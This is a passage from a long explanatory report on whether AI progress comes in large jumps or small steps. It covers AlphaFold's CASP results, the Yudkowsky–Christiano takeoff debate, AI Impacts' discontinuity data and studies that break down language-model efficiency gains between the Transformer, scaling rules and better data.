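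In the category for proteins with no known relative to use as a template, AlphaFold scored 52.8 and the runner-up 36.6, according to *Before and after AlphaFold2*. Each score is the sum of how far a group's predictions were above the average entry. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who had also competed, estimated that the advance equalled about 1.8 contests' worth of progress at the recent rate. He attributed about half of it to simple ideas and half to sophisticated engineering of the network. He based this split on personal judgement, not on tests that removed parts of the system.

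AlQuraishi thought that academics had missed a chance to do almost as well as AlphaFold. Xu's group had predicted distances but used a basic folding program. The runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, had an excellent folding program but still predicted contacts. Together they might have come close, but groups kept their methods secret until each contest ended, so ideas spread only once every two years. Academic laboratories also had hardly any professional software engineers. DeepMind's team had about ten researchers, against perhaps a few hundred in universities, but they could share results constantly. Drug companies, with far more employees and an obvious interest in the problem, had invested almost nothing in it.

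Other groups caught up with this first AlphaFold by the next contest, though DeepMind released no code and took many months to publish the full details. By 2020 several had substantially surpassed it, and even automatic services performed at about its level.

### AlphaFold 2 keeps the biology

They caught up with a system that DeepMind had already abandoned. For the 2020 contest, DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2. Jumper, Evans and colleagues call it a completely different model in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021). The median error in its predicted backbones, the central chains of the proteins, was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. AlQuraishi writes in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that the first AlphaFold gave the best prediction for about a third of the proteins in the previous contest, while AlphaFold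 2 did so for 88 of 97. He had not expected such accuracy until the end of the decade.

AlphaFold 2 starts by collecting and aligning related protein sequences, as earlier methods had done. The network then keeps two tables, one describing the aligned sequences and the other describing every pair of positions in the protein. Dozens of layers pass information back and forth between the tables, so that an early estimate of the structure can change which evolutionary evidence the network weights most heavily. A final module turns the result into positions for all the atoms except hydrogen. The program feeds its output back through the network several more times to refine it. Training adjusts all the network's stages together, based on errors in the final structure.

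If two amino acids are 5 ångströms apart, and the second is 6 from a third, then the first and third cannot be more than 11 apart. AlphaFold 2 makes this rule easy to learn, without imposing it, by updating its information about each pair of amino acids using the other two sides of such triangles. AlQuraishi, in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), draws the general lesson that designers should build knowledge into how a network learns rather than add it as fixed constraints.

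AlphaFold 2 used far more human knowledge than AlphaGo Zero. It kept the alignments and facts about how atoms bond, and it could still use known structures of related proteins as templates. AlphaGo Zero generated its training data by playing Go against itself, but AlphaFold 2 had to learn from the structures of around 100,000 different proteins that laboratories had worked out over decades.

Many of the older techniques for predicting protein structure became unnecessary. Since 2008, CASP had run a separate category for refining rough predictions, on the assumption that reaching atomic accuracy would require simulating physics. Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that the 2020 results suggested otherwise. AlphaFold 2 still ends with a short physical calculation, which removes impossible bonds and collisions between atoms but does not make the prediction more accurate by the usual measures.

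AlQuraishi thought the system contained the equivalent of six or seven solid machine-learning papers, closely fitted together. A historian could count this as one large insight or several smaller ones, as with the move generators in Sharp, the Arimaa program.

### Why academics were overtaken, and how they caught up

AlQuraishi attributed DeepMind's success first to the particular people on its team and then to its organization. Experienced researchers worked full time on one goal, and 18 of them were joint first authors of their contest abstract. University laboratories depend on students and temporary researchers who need work they can call their own. Compute mattered too, and DeepMind ran about 128 TPUs for several weeks. However, Kryshtafovych and colleagues point out that the other groups together probably had far more people and computers than DeepMind, split among competing projects.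 These explanations are plausible, but people proposed them after seeing who won, and they rest on a single case.

After reading the full method, AlQuraishi estimated that academics would have needed at least five or six years to reach the same result on their own. Yet in June 2021, less than seven months after the contest results, David Baker's group at the University of Washington released RoseTTAFold. Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe its accuracy as similar to AlphaFold 2's, though somewhat lower on the contest's proteins. DeepMind published its own paper and code in July.

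The two periods measure different things, since a rival can need five years to come up with an idea but only months to use one that already exists. Baker's group knew that the problem was solvable and had heard an outline of the solution at the contest's conference. AlQuraishi was estimating how long people would have taken without knowing either. To judge academic progress fairly, he compared the best academic methods before AlphaFold 2 appeared, and noted that even their improvement since 2018 came largely from copying the first AlphaFold.

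DeepMind had released the code for running AlphaFold 2 but not for training it. In 2022 OpenFold, a project led by AlQuraishi's laboratory, released a version that anyone could retrain and that matched the original's accuracy. In May 2024 DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3, which extended prediction to proteins bound to DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules, but they released no code with the paper. Within about six months several groups had built similar systems from the description, including Chai-1 from the company Chai Discovery and Boltz-1 from MIT. Boltz-1 was free for commercial use, unlike AlphaFold 3.

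### Four successes side by side

| Field | Newcomer's margin | Made largely useless | Kept | Time for rivals to convert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 2012 | 16.4% error against 26.2% | Hand-designed features | Labelled photographs | About a year |
| Speech, 2009–2012 | 18.5% error against 27.4% on telephone calls | Gaussian mixtures | Most of the recognizer, at first | Up to three years, with several companies moving together |
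| Translation, 2014–2016 | 60–87% of the gap to human ratings in the pairs above | Phrase tables and their rules | Translated sentences | A year or two |
| Proteins, 2020 | 0.96 Å error against 2.8 Å | Separate folding and refinement programs | Alignments, known structures, geometry | About seven months to come close |

People remember these cases because the new design won, so the cases cannot show how often new designs win. The same contests included attempts that hardly anyone remembers. In the 2013 ImageNet contest, a two-person team that included a high-school student tried a method called a relevance vector machine. They had hoped to match the best systems, but their method got 82% of the pictures wrong.

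AlQuraishi entered CASP in 2018 with a new network of his own design, trained as a whole to go from sequence information to a finished structure. It did badly, which he blamed mainly on its not using evolutionary evidence about which positions change together. Two years later AlphaFold 2 combined that evidence with training the whole system at once, so the 2018 result had been a poor guide to the idea's value.

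## How often large insights occur

Two fields can make the same total progress but differ in lumpiness, or how much of that progress comes from a few large advances. As an invented example, suppose the best programs for two games each gain 1,000 Elo points in a decade through ten advances. In the first game, every advance adds 100 points. In the second, one advance adds 820 points and the other nine add 20 each. Lacking the largest advance is a much greater disadvantage in the second game. A program with that advance beats an otherwise equal rival without it about 64% of the time in the first game and over 99% of the time in the second.

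A large idea doesn't always cause a sudden jump. If the 820-point idea adds only 80 points in its first year, and programmers take most of the decade to gain the rest, the ratings in the two games rise almost equally smoothly. Hanson thinks this is common. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, he said that big insights usually need many small matching ones before they work, which evens out the pace. For example, the search method behind Crazy Stone needed Go patterns before it worked on the full board.

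Performance records can show how often jumps occur, but they may miss large ideas that improve performance slowly. Jumps matter more to whether one lab overtakes another, because rivals have time to copy an idea whose benefits take years to arrive.

### What one spectacular case can show

Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence of lumpy progress. Hanson replied in 2018 that one big research gain should hardly change anyone's estimate of how gains in AI vary in size, just as one unusually big earthquake should hardly change the estimate for earthquakes. He added that two big gains in a row would be stronger evidence.

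Suppose one person thinks a field has a big year once in 20 years on average, and another thinks it has one every five years. Over 30 years, the probability of at least one big year is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, on the first view and 1 − 0.8³⁰, or more than 99%, on the second. Both people expected a big year, so seeing one does little to settle their disagreement. The probability of two big years in a row at some point in the 30 is about 7% on the first view and 64% on the second, so seeing such a pair favours the second view by a factor of more than nine.

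Hanson accepted that AlphaGo was a lump. He told AI Impacts that it was consistent with how lumpy progress in computing had been over the previous 70 years, but not with smooth progress shared equally among all teams.

By 2021 Yudkowsky was citing AlphaFold 2 alongside AlphaGo. Whether these count as two large jumps in a row depends on how many problems one is watching. If a hundred AI problems each have a one-in-20 chance of a large jump in any given year, about five will have one each year, and someone who hears only about those five will think large jumps are normal. A fair count has to start with a list of problems chosen without regard to whether they had jumps.

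### Citations as a measure of lumpiness

Hanson suggested such a count in 2018, using research paper citations. Disciplines differ in how much their authors cite, so one first divides a paper's citations, *c*, by the average for its discipline and year, *c*₀. A paper with 60 citations in a discipline that averages 20 then counts the same as one with 15 in a discipline that averages five, because each has three times the average. After this adjustment, most disciplines have nearly the same distribution, with many papers that receive few citations and a few that receive a great many.

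Hanson reasoned that bigger advances should collect more citations, so a field with lumpier progress should also have lumpier citations. If progress in AI, or only in machine learning over the previous five years, were unusually lumpy, citations to its papers should depart from the curve common to other fields. He proposed this as a test and expected to find no large difference, but he had not yet measured machine learning separately.

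Hanson soon added the caveat that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field instead of its size. The most important paper on each of the two imaginary games would then get the same number of citations, whether it was worth 100 points or 820. Every field has a first-ranked advance, a second-ranked one and so on, so all fields would have the same curve, however lumpy their progress. He thought this would be surprising and wanted clear evidence before believing it.

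The caveat seems more serious than he allowed. Researchers cite papers partly because others already have, and that habit alone could produce similar citation curves in very different fields. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that progress in AI is no lumpier than in other fields.

### Jumps in long records of performance

A more direct approach is to look at how well systems performed each year. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected such records for Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem), game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, optimization problems such as scheduling, and machine learning. Progress was mostly incremental and fairly smooth from year to year. Better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware.

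Progress varied widely around these averages. Programs for Boolean satisfiability improved by 5% to 15% a year overall, but some problems took almost as long as they had two years before, while others took a tiny fraction of the time. In one series of matches between Go programs and young human players, the head start a program needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change in three others. Grace called the survey a collection of first glances. It also ends in 2013, when deep learning had just begun to spread.

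AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept updating until 2020, searched for jumps directly. It measured each one in years of progress at the earlier rate:

jump = (new value − old value) / (earlier gain per year) − (years since the old value).

Suppose a measure had been rising by two units a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and now stands at 800. At the earlier rate, the rise of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the size of the jump is 95 years. The researchers called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new value plainly departed from it.

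They examined 38 trends and found ten events that caused robust jumps of more than a century's progress at the previous rate. Twelve of the trends contained at least one such jump. The first transatlantic telegraph cable put the speed of sending a message across the ocean about 2,085 years ahead of its trend. On average, though, robust jumps of over a century accounted for only 14% of a trend's total progress, or 38% in the trends that had any.

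The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat these figures as a loose upper limit for similar technologies. The study is limited as a guide to AI because most of its trends concern physical things such as bridges, ships and aircraft. Only two concern AI, and neither contained a jump of even ten years.

AlexNet's error rate in the ImageNet contest was about ten percentage points below the runner-up's. That gap would equal more than ten years of progress only if the best error had been falling by less than a point a year, and it had fallen faster than that in the contest's first two years. Two years is too short a trend to estimate the size of the jump precisely. Still, AlexNet may have put the field only a few years ahead of schedule, even though nearly all its rivals adopted its design within a year.

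The other AI trend was the rating of the best chess program on a list kept by the Swedish Chess Computer Association, from 1984 to 2018. Grace, the first author of the AI Impacts study, had used the same list, so the two sets of chess findings are not independent. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year, so a ten-year jump would require a sudden gain of more than 500 points.

Grace found one visible jump in chess, in 2008. That year the Swedish association moved to faster computers, which raised the average program's rating by about 120 points, and added a new program called Rybka 3. Two other rating lists also rose sharply when Rybka 3 appeared, although their hardware had not changed, so faster computers explain only part of the jump. The jump was still too small to count as ten years of progress.

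The neural networks later used in chess would not have reached that threshold either. At the ordinary rate of 50 points a year, AlphaZero's lead of 50 to 100 points over Stockfish equaled one or two years of progress. The gain from the learned evaluation that Stockfish adopted in 2020, after the AI Impacts data end, equaled two or three years.

Individual algorithms have improved much less evenly. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, studied 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks. Each family contains different methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new method as an improvement only if, in the worst case, its number of steps grows more slowly with the size of the problem. For example, an old method might need about *n*² steps to handle *n* items, and a new one about *n* log *n*. The new method would then take about a hundred times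 fewer steps for a thousand items, and about 50,000 times fewer for a million.

The average algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, and just under half the families improved little or not at all. But 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because a method whose number of steps grew exponentially was replaced by one whose number of steps grew far more slowly. One problem, finding the best way to arrange a search tree, had two such improvements in 1971. Sherry and Thompson contrast these "large, but infrequent" gains with the smooth progress of computer hardware.

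The definition of an improvement accounts for some of this lumpiness. A refinement that makes a program 30% faster on problems of every size is left out of the record because it does not change how the number of steps grows with problem size. Some algorithm families may also show no improvement because their first algorithm was already the best possible. Improvements that do count may be useless in practice. The fixed overhead of a famous 1990 method for multiplying matrices, and of its successors, is so large that Sherry and Thompson know of no working implementation.

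Their study covers only exact algorithms, which guarantee the right answer, while neural networks usually give approximate ones. But it suggests how Grace's smooth curves could be compatible with large insights. A chess program or a physics simulation contains many algorithms. If each improves in rare large steps at different times, the whole system can still improve fairly steadily.

### How the choice of measure makes or hides a jump

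Whether progress counts as a jump can depend on which curve is fitted to the earlier data. AI Impacts studied the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876. Their tonnage jumped ahead of the trend by between ten and a hundred years on 11 occasions if the trend is assumed to be linear or exponential, but never by even ten years if it is assumed to be hyperbolic, which steepens faster than an exponential curve. Fitting a hyperbola also reduces the jump for the *Great Eastern*, an unusually large civilian ship, from about 400 years to 11 or 13.

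The size of an advance depends just as much on what is measured. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight. But AI Impacts found no clear sign that they released more energy per dollar than earlier explosives, although the evidence on cost is weak.

The 38 trends differ in how closely they track what people were trying to achieve:

| Kind of measure | Trends | Trends with a jump of over a century |
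|---|---|---|
| One feature of a product, such as the size of a ship | 16 | 11 |
| One technical feature, such as the brightness of a light | 8 | 3 |
| How well a product serves its purpose, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 |

These counts include jumps that were not robust, and six trends are too few to prove much, but the pattern makes sense. Shipbuilders want ships that carry cargo or win battles at a reasonable cost, so they may leave size alone for decades and then suddenly find a reason to increase it. They are less likely to neglect a large possible improvement in how well a ship serves its main purpose. An Elo rating measures how well a game program serves its main purpose, since the people who write these programs want them to win.

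Yudkowsky worries about the opposite mistake, in which someone finds a measure afterwards that makes an upheaval look gradual. The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Somebody publishes a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200, even though the growth rate is the same.

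Grace makes a similar point about chess. If a program keeps doubling in speed, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, while its Elo rating rises in roughly a straight line. Progress that slows down on one measure is always speeding up on some other, so the right measure depends on what one wants to predict. To predict whether one laboratory can overtake another, one should use the measure on which they are competing.

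No trend can predict the first success at something. AI Impacts sets these cases aside in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, because every measure that starts at zero must leave zero once. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with human-level ability at most tasks.) Yudkowsky's favourite examples are mostly first successes. He points out, for instance, that the Wright brothers did not first build an aeroplane that flew 80% slower.

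### Do crowded fields progress more smoothly?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks large jumps occur when few people work on a problem, because a well-funded newcomer can find big improvements that nobody has tried. He thinks progress comes in smaller steps when many people work on it, because somebody will usually build a slightly worse version of any breakthrough first.

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in an online chat. Christiano said that a jump like AlphaGo happens when a large laboratory takes over from single programmers. Grace's survey supports his description of computer Go. Individuals or pairs had written Zen, Crazy Stone and Pachi, and university groups had written Fuego and MoGo.

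The following week, in a second conversation with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who also forecasts AI progress, Christiano tried to calculate how far ahead of the trend DeepMind had been. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980. One stone is the difference in strength that a free stone at the start of the game makes up for. By his reading, the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best program of four years earlier, or about on trend. AlphaGo Zero was roughly eight stones stronger than that version, and he estimated that it was five years ahead of the trend.

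Yudkowsky objected to counting in stones because someone could have searched for a measure that made the result look predictable in hindsight. He said the obvious measure was Elo. Christiano replied that he had been using "stone" to mean a fixed number of Elo points, but his answer changed when he redid the calculation. He put AlphaGo Zero about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that was 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. After allowing for better hardware and for ratings inflated by self-play, he settled on about ten years.

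A ten-year jump is large for AI, but it is at the bottom of the range that AI Impacts calls moderate, and AI Impacts' completed case studies do not include Go. Facebook's copy was beating top professionals about six months after the AlphaGo Zero paper appeared, so the jump doesn't mean that DeepMind had a ten-year lead.

Christiano considered AlphaGo an early innovation in a field that had attracted "extremely little investment". He argued that such innovations start small and, as they become important, grow into industries with more money and steadier progress. He regarded nuclear weapons as the closest to an exception, but even they took years and tens of billions of dollars to develop, and the United States accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. He asked Yudkowsky for other examples of technologies with such an abrupt effect.

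Yudkowsky suggested the Wright Flyer as an example. He also doubted that heavy spending on a field makes every part of it crowded. He had told Christiano in their first debate that big advances often come where "investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". People spent a great deal on transport when the Wright brothers flew, and on military research when physicists built the first nuclear reactor, but very little of that money went to those devices. Similarly, companies were investing billions in better software while only one medium-sized team with Google's chips was building anything like AlphaGo. Even if trillions of dollars went into AI, the most important system could still be an odd prototype that received little of the money.

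Both men can explain AlphaGo because they draw the boundary of the field in different places. Few people worked on computer Go compared with software as a whole. Similarly, few people were building aeroplanes in 1903, but many more were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships. If one can draw the boundary after the event, one can always place a jump in a field where few people worked, and no jump could count as evidence against Christiano's theory.

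The historical comparisons are just as flexible. Yudkowsky prefers nuclear bombs, Bitcoin and the first aeroplane, while Christiano prefers chess programs, computers and the world economy. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this kind of exchange by an old name, "reference class tennis", and remarks that AI can be compared to so many things that one can get any result one wants.

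One way to test the theory is to define each field by a task people want done and count everyone who works on it by any method. Machine translation was a crowded field in this sense, and its history fits Christiano's view fairly well. He expects a new technology to start out worse than the old one, and people in a big field to notice it before it pulls ahead. Neural translation started out behind the best existing system and took about two years to overtake it.

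Protein structure is harder for Christiano to explain. Perhaps a few hundred academics were working on it, yet AlphaFold 2's median error was about a third of the next best method's. When Yudkowsky raised this case, Christiano said that he did not know how large the community was and guessed that the result had little economic value. He could also point out that the academics worked in small separate groups and that drug companies had invested almost nothing. That defence seems reasonable, but it changes the theory. Under the revised theory, jumps are prevented by several well-funded, concentrated efforts on the same task, and a field can have hundreds of researchers but no such effort.

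If crowded fields do progress more smoothly, it may be because engineers gather where small improvements are available, rather than because having more engineers makes the steps smaller. A problem that offers many small, profitable improvements can keep thousands of engineers busy, while a problem that needs one rare idea gives most of them nothing useful to do. In that case, putting a thousand more people on a problem that needs a rare idea might bring the idea sooner without making the jump any smaller.

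## Language models: insight, refinement or scale

Thousands of engineers work on language models, so if crowding makes a field's progress smoother, the effect should be visible here. In the best-known estimate, progress does look smooth. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared hundreds of published models and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. By that estimate, models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, not counting gains from bigger computers.

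An eight-month halving time suggests a steady stream of new ideas. Later work suggests instead that one design change produced most of the gain, and that its value kept rising because developers added more compute. Other researchers attribute much of the gain to better training text.

### From recurrent networks to the Transformer

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Until 2017 most of the best neural ones were recurrent networks. A recurrent network goes through a text one token at a time and stores what it has seen so far in a list of numbers called the state. At each step it calculates

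*h*ₜ = *F*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ),

where *x*ₜ is the new token, *h*ₜ₋₁ the old state and *h*ₜ the new one. The usual kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. It adds gates, learned controls that set how much of the memory to erase and how much of the new token to store, so that information can last for more steps.

The network cannot calculate the 500th state until it has finished the 499th. A GPU has thousands of parallel arithmetic units, and most of them sit idle while a single chain of steps runs. Engineers can keep more of them busy by training on many texts at once, but past a certain number, extra texts add little to each round of learning, and the chain within each text stays as long. Information from the start of a long text must also persist through hundreds of updates to the state.

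Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Google, introduced the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). It kept the attention that the Montreal translation group had added to its recurrent network but removed the recurrence.

In a Transformer layer, each token produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens it may look at, by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. It then turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and averages the values using those weights. For a whole text at once, this is

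softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) *V*,

where *Q*, *K* and *V* hold all the queries, keys and values, *d* is the length of each key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. If three tokens get scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division by √*d*, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so most of the information comes from the first.

A Transformer layer can process each token without first computing the result for the one before it. During training the whole text is already known, so the chip can work on every position at once, with a mask that hides later tokens from earlier ones. For a text of 1,000 tokens, an LSTM layer needs 1,000 sequential steps, while a Transformer layer needs a few large matrix multiplications, which GPUs and TPUs do very efficiently. However, the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the text quadruples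 it. A trained Transformer also still generates text one token at a time, so parallel processing helps mainly during training.

The first results came in translation. On a standard English–German test, the smaller of the two Transformers scored 27.3 on BLEU, compared with 24.6 for Google's LSTM translator, and by the paper's estimate it used a seventh of the compute. Google had only recently replaced its phrase-based system with that LSTM translator. Almost all of the Transformer's parts, including attention and residual connections, already existed, but nobody had shown that a translator could work better without recurrence.

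### How an advantage grows with compute

A compute-equivalent gain is the number of times more compute an old method needs to match a new one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, point out that this number can vary with the amount of compute. They define it as a function *f* such that the old method with compute *C* performs as well as the new one with compute *C*/*f*(*C*).

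Researchers measure a language model's performance by its loss, which is low when the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. For example, a model that always split its probability evenly among about 200 tokens, one of them correct, would have a loss of 5.3. No model can reach a loss of zero, because text is never fully predictable. More compute reduces the loss above this unavoidable minimum, roughly as a power of the compute over the range researchers have measured.

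Suppose the excess loss is *A·C*^(−*a*) for the old design and *B·C*^(−*b*) for the new one. Let *C*′ be the compute the new design needs to match the old one at *C*. Then

*B·C*′^(−*b*) = *A·C*^(−*a*), so *C*′ = (*B*/*A*)^(1/*b*) · *C*^(*a*/*b*).

The gain is *C*/*C*′, which equals a constant times

*C*^(1 − *a*/*b*).

If the two exponents are equal, the power is zero and the gain is the same at every size. If *b* is larger than *a*, the new design is a scale-dependent improvement, and its gain rises with size without limit as long as the two curves hold.

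In this formula *C* is the old design's compute. People usually know the new model's compute, *C*′, and want to know how much the old design would have needed. The same algebra then gives a gain proportional to *C*′^(*b*/*a* − 1).

Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.089 for a Transformer much like the original. The difference looks tiny. A hundred times more compute removes about 27% of the LSTM's excess loss and about 34% of the Transformer's. But because each further reduction in loss costs so much compute, a slightly better exponent saves a great deal of it. Their fitted curves give roughly these figures:

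| Operations used by the Transformer | Operations an LSTM needs to match it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6.5 × 10¹⁵ | 6.5 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | 29 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 130 |
| 10²¹ | 6 × 10²³ | 600 |

From each row to the next, the Transformer's compute rises 100-fold and the gain rises by a factor of 100^0.328, or about 4.5, with no improvement to the Transformer itself. The other formula gives the same factor, since the LSTM's compute rises about 450-fold per row and 450^0.247 is also about 4.5.

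The measure counts operations regardless of how busy the chip is, so it leaves out the Transformer's better use of parallel hardware, which was the reason for removing recurrence. An LSTM that needs 600 times the operations would probably need far more than 600 times the chips or the time.

### Taking the 22,000 apart

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find which changes had produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues reported. They first tested the small refinements that engineers have made to the Transformer since 2017, undoing them one at a time in a network of 3.6 million parameters (adjustable numbers).

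Most of the refinements had little effect. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from rescaling the numbers that enter each part of a layer instead of those that leave it. A newer way of encoding token order gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a different curve for transforming numbers between layers gave a 1.17-fold gain. The choice of schedule for lowering the learning rate made less than a 5% difference. Papers that introduced a technique tended to report much larger gains than later papers that used it only for comparison.

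The gains also overlapped. When the researchers undid four of the refinements together, they lost a factor of 1.33, although multiplying the separate results predicted 3.55. All the changes they tested, including the step from LSTM to Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain together, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T. Removal tests on Wu's Arimaa program could count the same gain twice for a similar reason. The 1.33 figure is uncertain. It comes from curves fitted to many runs, and comparing individual training runs gives 2.7, which would still mean some overlap but much less.

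Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other papers for changes they had not tested. They allowed about twofold for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, threefold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. That brought the total to 75.8, still only about 1/290 of 22,000.

The missing factor mostly disappeared when they looked at larger amounts of compute. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, fitted a curve to each, and extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a leading model in 2023. Replacing the Transformer with an LSTM changed the exponent a lot, while undoing the later refinements to the Transformer barely changed it, from 0.093 to 0.089.

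The only other large scale-dependent change they found was a better split of compute between model size and data, which was hard to classify as either insight or tuning. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that, with ten times the compute, a model should be about 5.4 times as large but train on only about 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, roughly threefold each, and trained a model called Chinchilla to show it.

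Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates that the two rules perform about equally at 10²⁰ operations and that the newer one is ahead by tenfold or more at the largest scales. That may be why the mistake lasted two years. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) suggests that the mistake did little harm until training runs became huge, and that finding it meant paying for many huge runs.

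At the 2023 budget, the total comes to about 3,360-fold:

| Change | Gain | log₁₀ of gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Scale-independent refinements | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Together | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. If two changes each make training ten times as efficient, they should count equally, even though the first raises the total from 1 to 10 and the second from 10 to 100. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the order of the changes doesn't affect their shares. The Transformer and the rebalancing together account for 3.12 of the 3.53, or 88%.

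If these figures are roughly right, the Transformer contributed far more than the rebalancing rule, which in turn contributed more than six years of refinements in the scale-independent row. The crowded field therefore did not progress in small steps, and the Transformer gives Yudkowsky an excellent example of one architectural insight outweighing accumulated detail.

Forethought, using the first version of the paper, estimates that the Transformer's gain was about 91-fold at the compute available when it came out in 2017. The rest of the 352-fold gain came later, as compute grew. Byrnes explains how this distorts the usual measurements of algorithmic progress. If developers switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only added compute for seven years, and the gain over an LSTM grew tenfold in that time, Ho and colleagues' method would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms even though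 the algorithms had not changed.

Forethought also estimates what would have happened without the extra compute. In the first version's figures, efficiency rose 21,400-fold by 2025 at the largest scales, but only 155-fold for models limited to 10¹⁸ operations. On a logarithmic scale, the smaller gain is about half of the larger. This doesn't mean that insight produced one half and compute the other, because part of the gain needed both. LSTMs would have benefited less from the extra compute, and the Transformer would have helped less without it, so there is no natural way to divide that part between insight and compute.

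### How far to trust the extrapolation

All the models Gundlach and colleagues trained had fewer than 30 million parameters. The LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, five orders of magnitude below the scale at which the 3,360-fold conclusion applies. They compared the refinements at a loss of 5.3, and a model with that loss cannot write a sensible sentence. In a newsletter essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Anson Ho calls drawing conclusions from such small experiments "heroically extrapolating". Ho, who was first author on the paper that gave the 22,000-fold estimate, points out that the scale dependence might itself change with scale.

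The researchers tested how much a small error in the exponents would change the total. They made the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger. When they kept the loss measured at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they didn't, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the progress in every case, so the 88% share is more robust than the 3,360 total. The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930 for the same period, about twice the revised figure.

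The estimated gain since 2012 depends heavily on the choice of LSTM. The paper's LSTM has a single layer, as two layers gave worse results. Its training recipe is based on the strongest LSTM work of 2017, so it is better than the language models of 2012, and the true gain could be larger than estimated. The gain could also be smaller, because engineers spent years learning to scale up Transformers while few people have studied how to scale up LSTMs, and the paper says that better settings might narrow the gap. One setting that might matter is how far back the training signal reaches. For the LSTM it was 32 tokens at a time, in texts of 128, whereas a Transformer can learn from links across the whole text.

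Earlier studies do not settle whether designs differ in their scaling exponents. Gundlach and colleagues cite a speech study in which Transformers scaled better than LSTMs, and a translation study in which ordinary Transformers and a Transformer-LSTM mixture scaled about equally well. The translation result suggests they may not differ, although the mixture still contains attention, which may be why it scaled well.

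The table may also misclassify some refinements. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts models as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought cites two other studies that estimate a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰, with the gain rising as compute grows. The two estimates differ widely, but if either is close, researchers found a third large scale-dependent change after 2017, when the field was crowded.

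The apparent pace of progress also depends on the baseline. If a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers differ only in getting more compute each year, their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year compared with LSTMs but, on the twofold assumption, not at all compared with ordinary Transformers. Comparisons with an old enough design can therefore keep showing fast algorithmic progress long after researchers have stopped introducing new algorithms.

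The target of 22,000 is still 6.5 times the revised total. Better data, wrong exponents or many small unmeasured improvements could explain the difference, but the target may also be too high. Ho concedes that his estimate assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false, and that progress could therefore be several times slower than he estimated.

### Better text

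In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress in language models comes from training them on better text. According to Ho's summary for Epoch AI, developers moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks developers care about. They now spend billions of dollars on data.

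Ho finds this plausible partly because the designs have changed so little. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, are both Transformers. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, but their architectures don't seem different enough to explain a gain that large.

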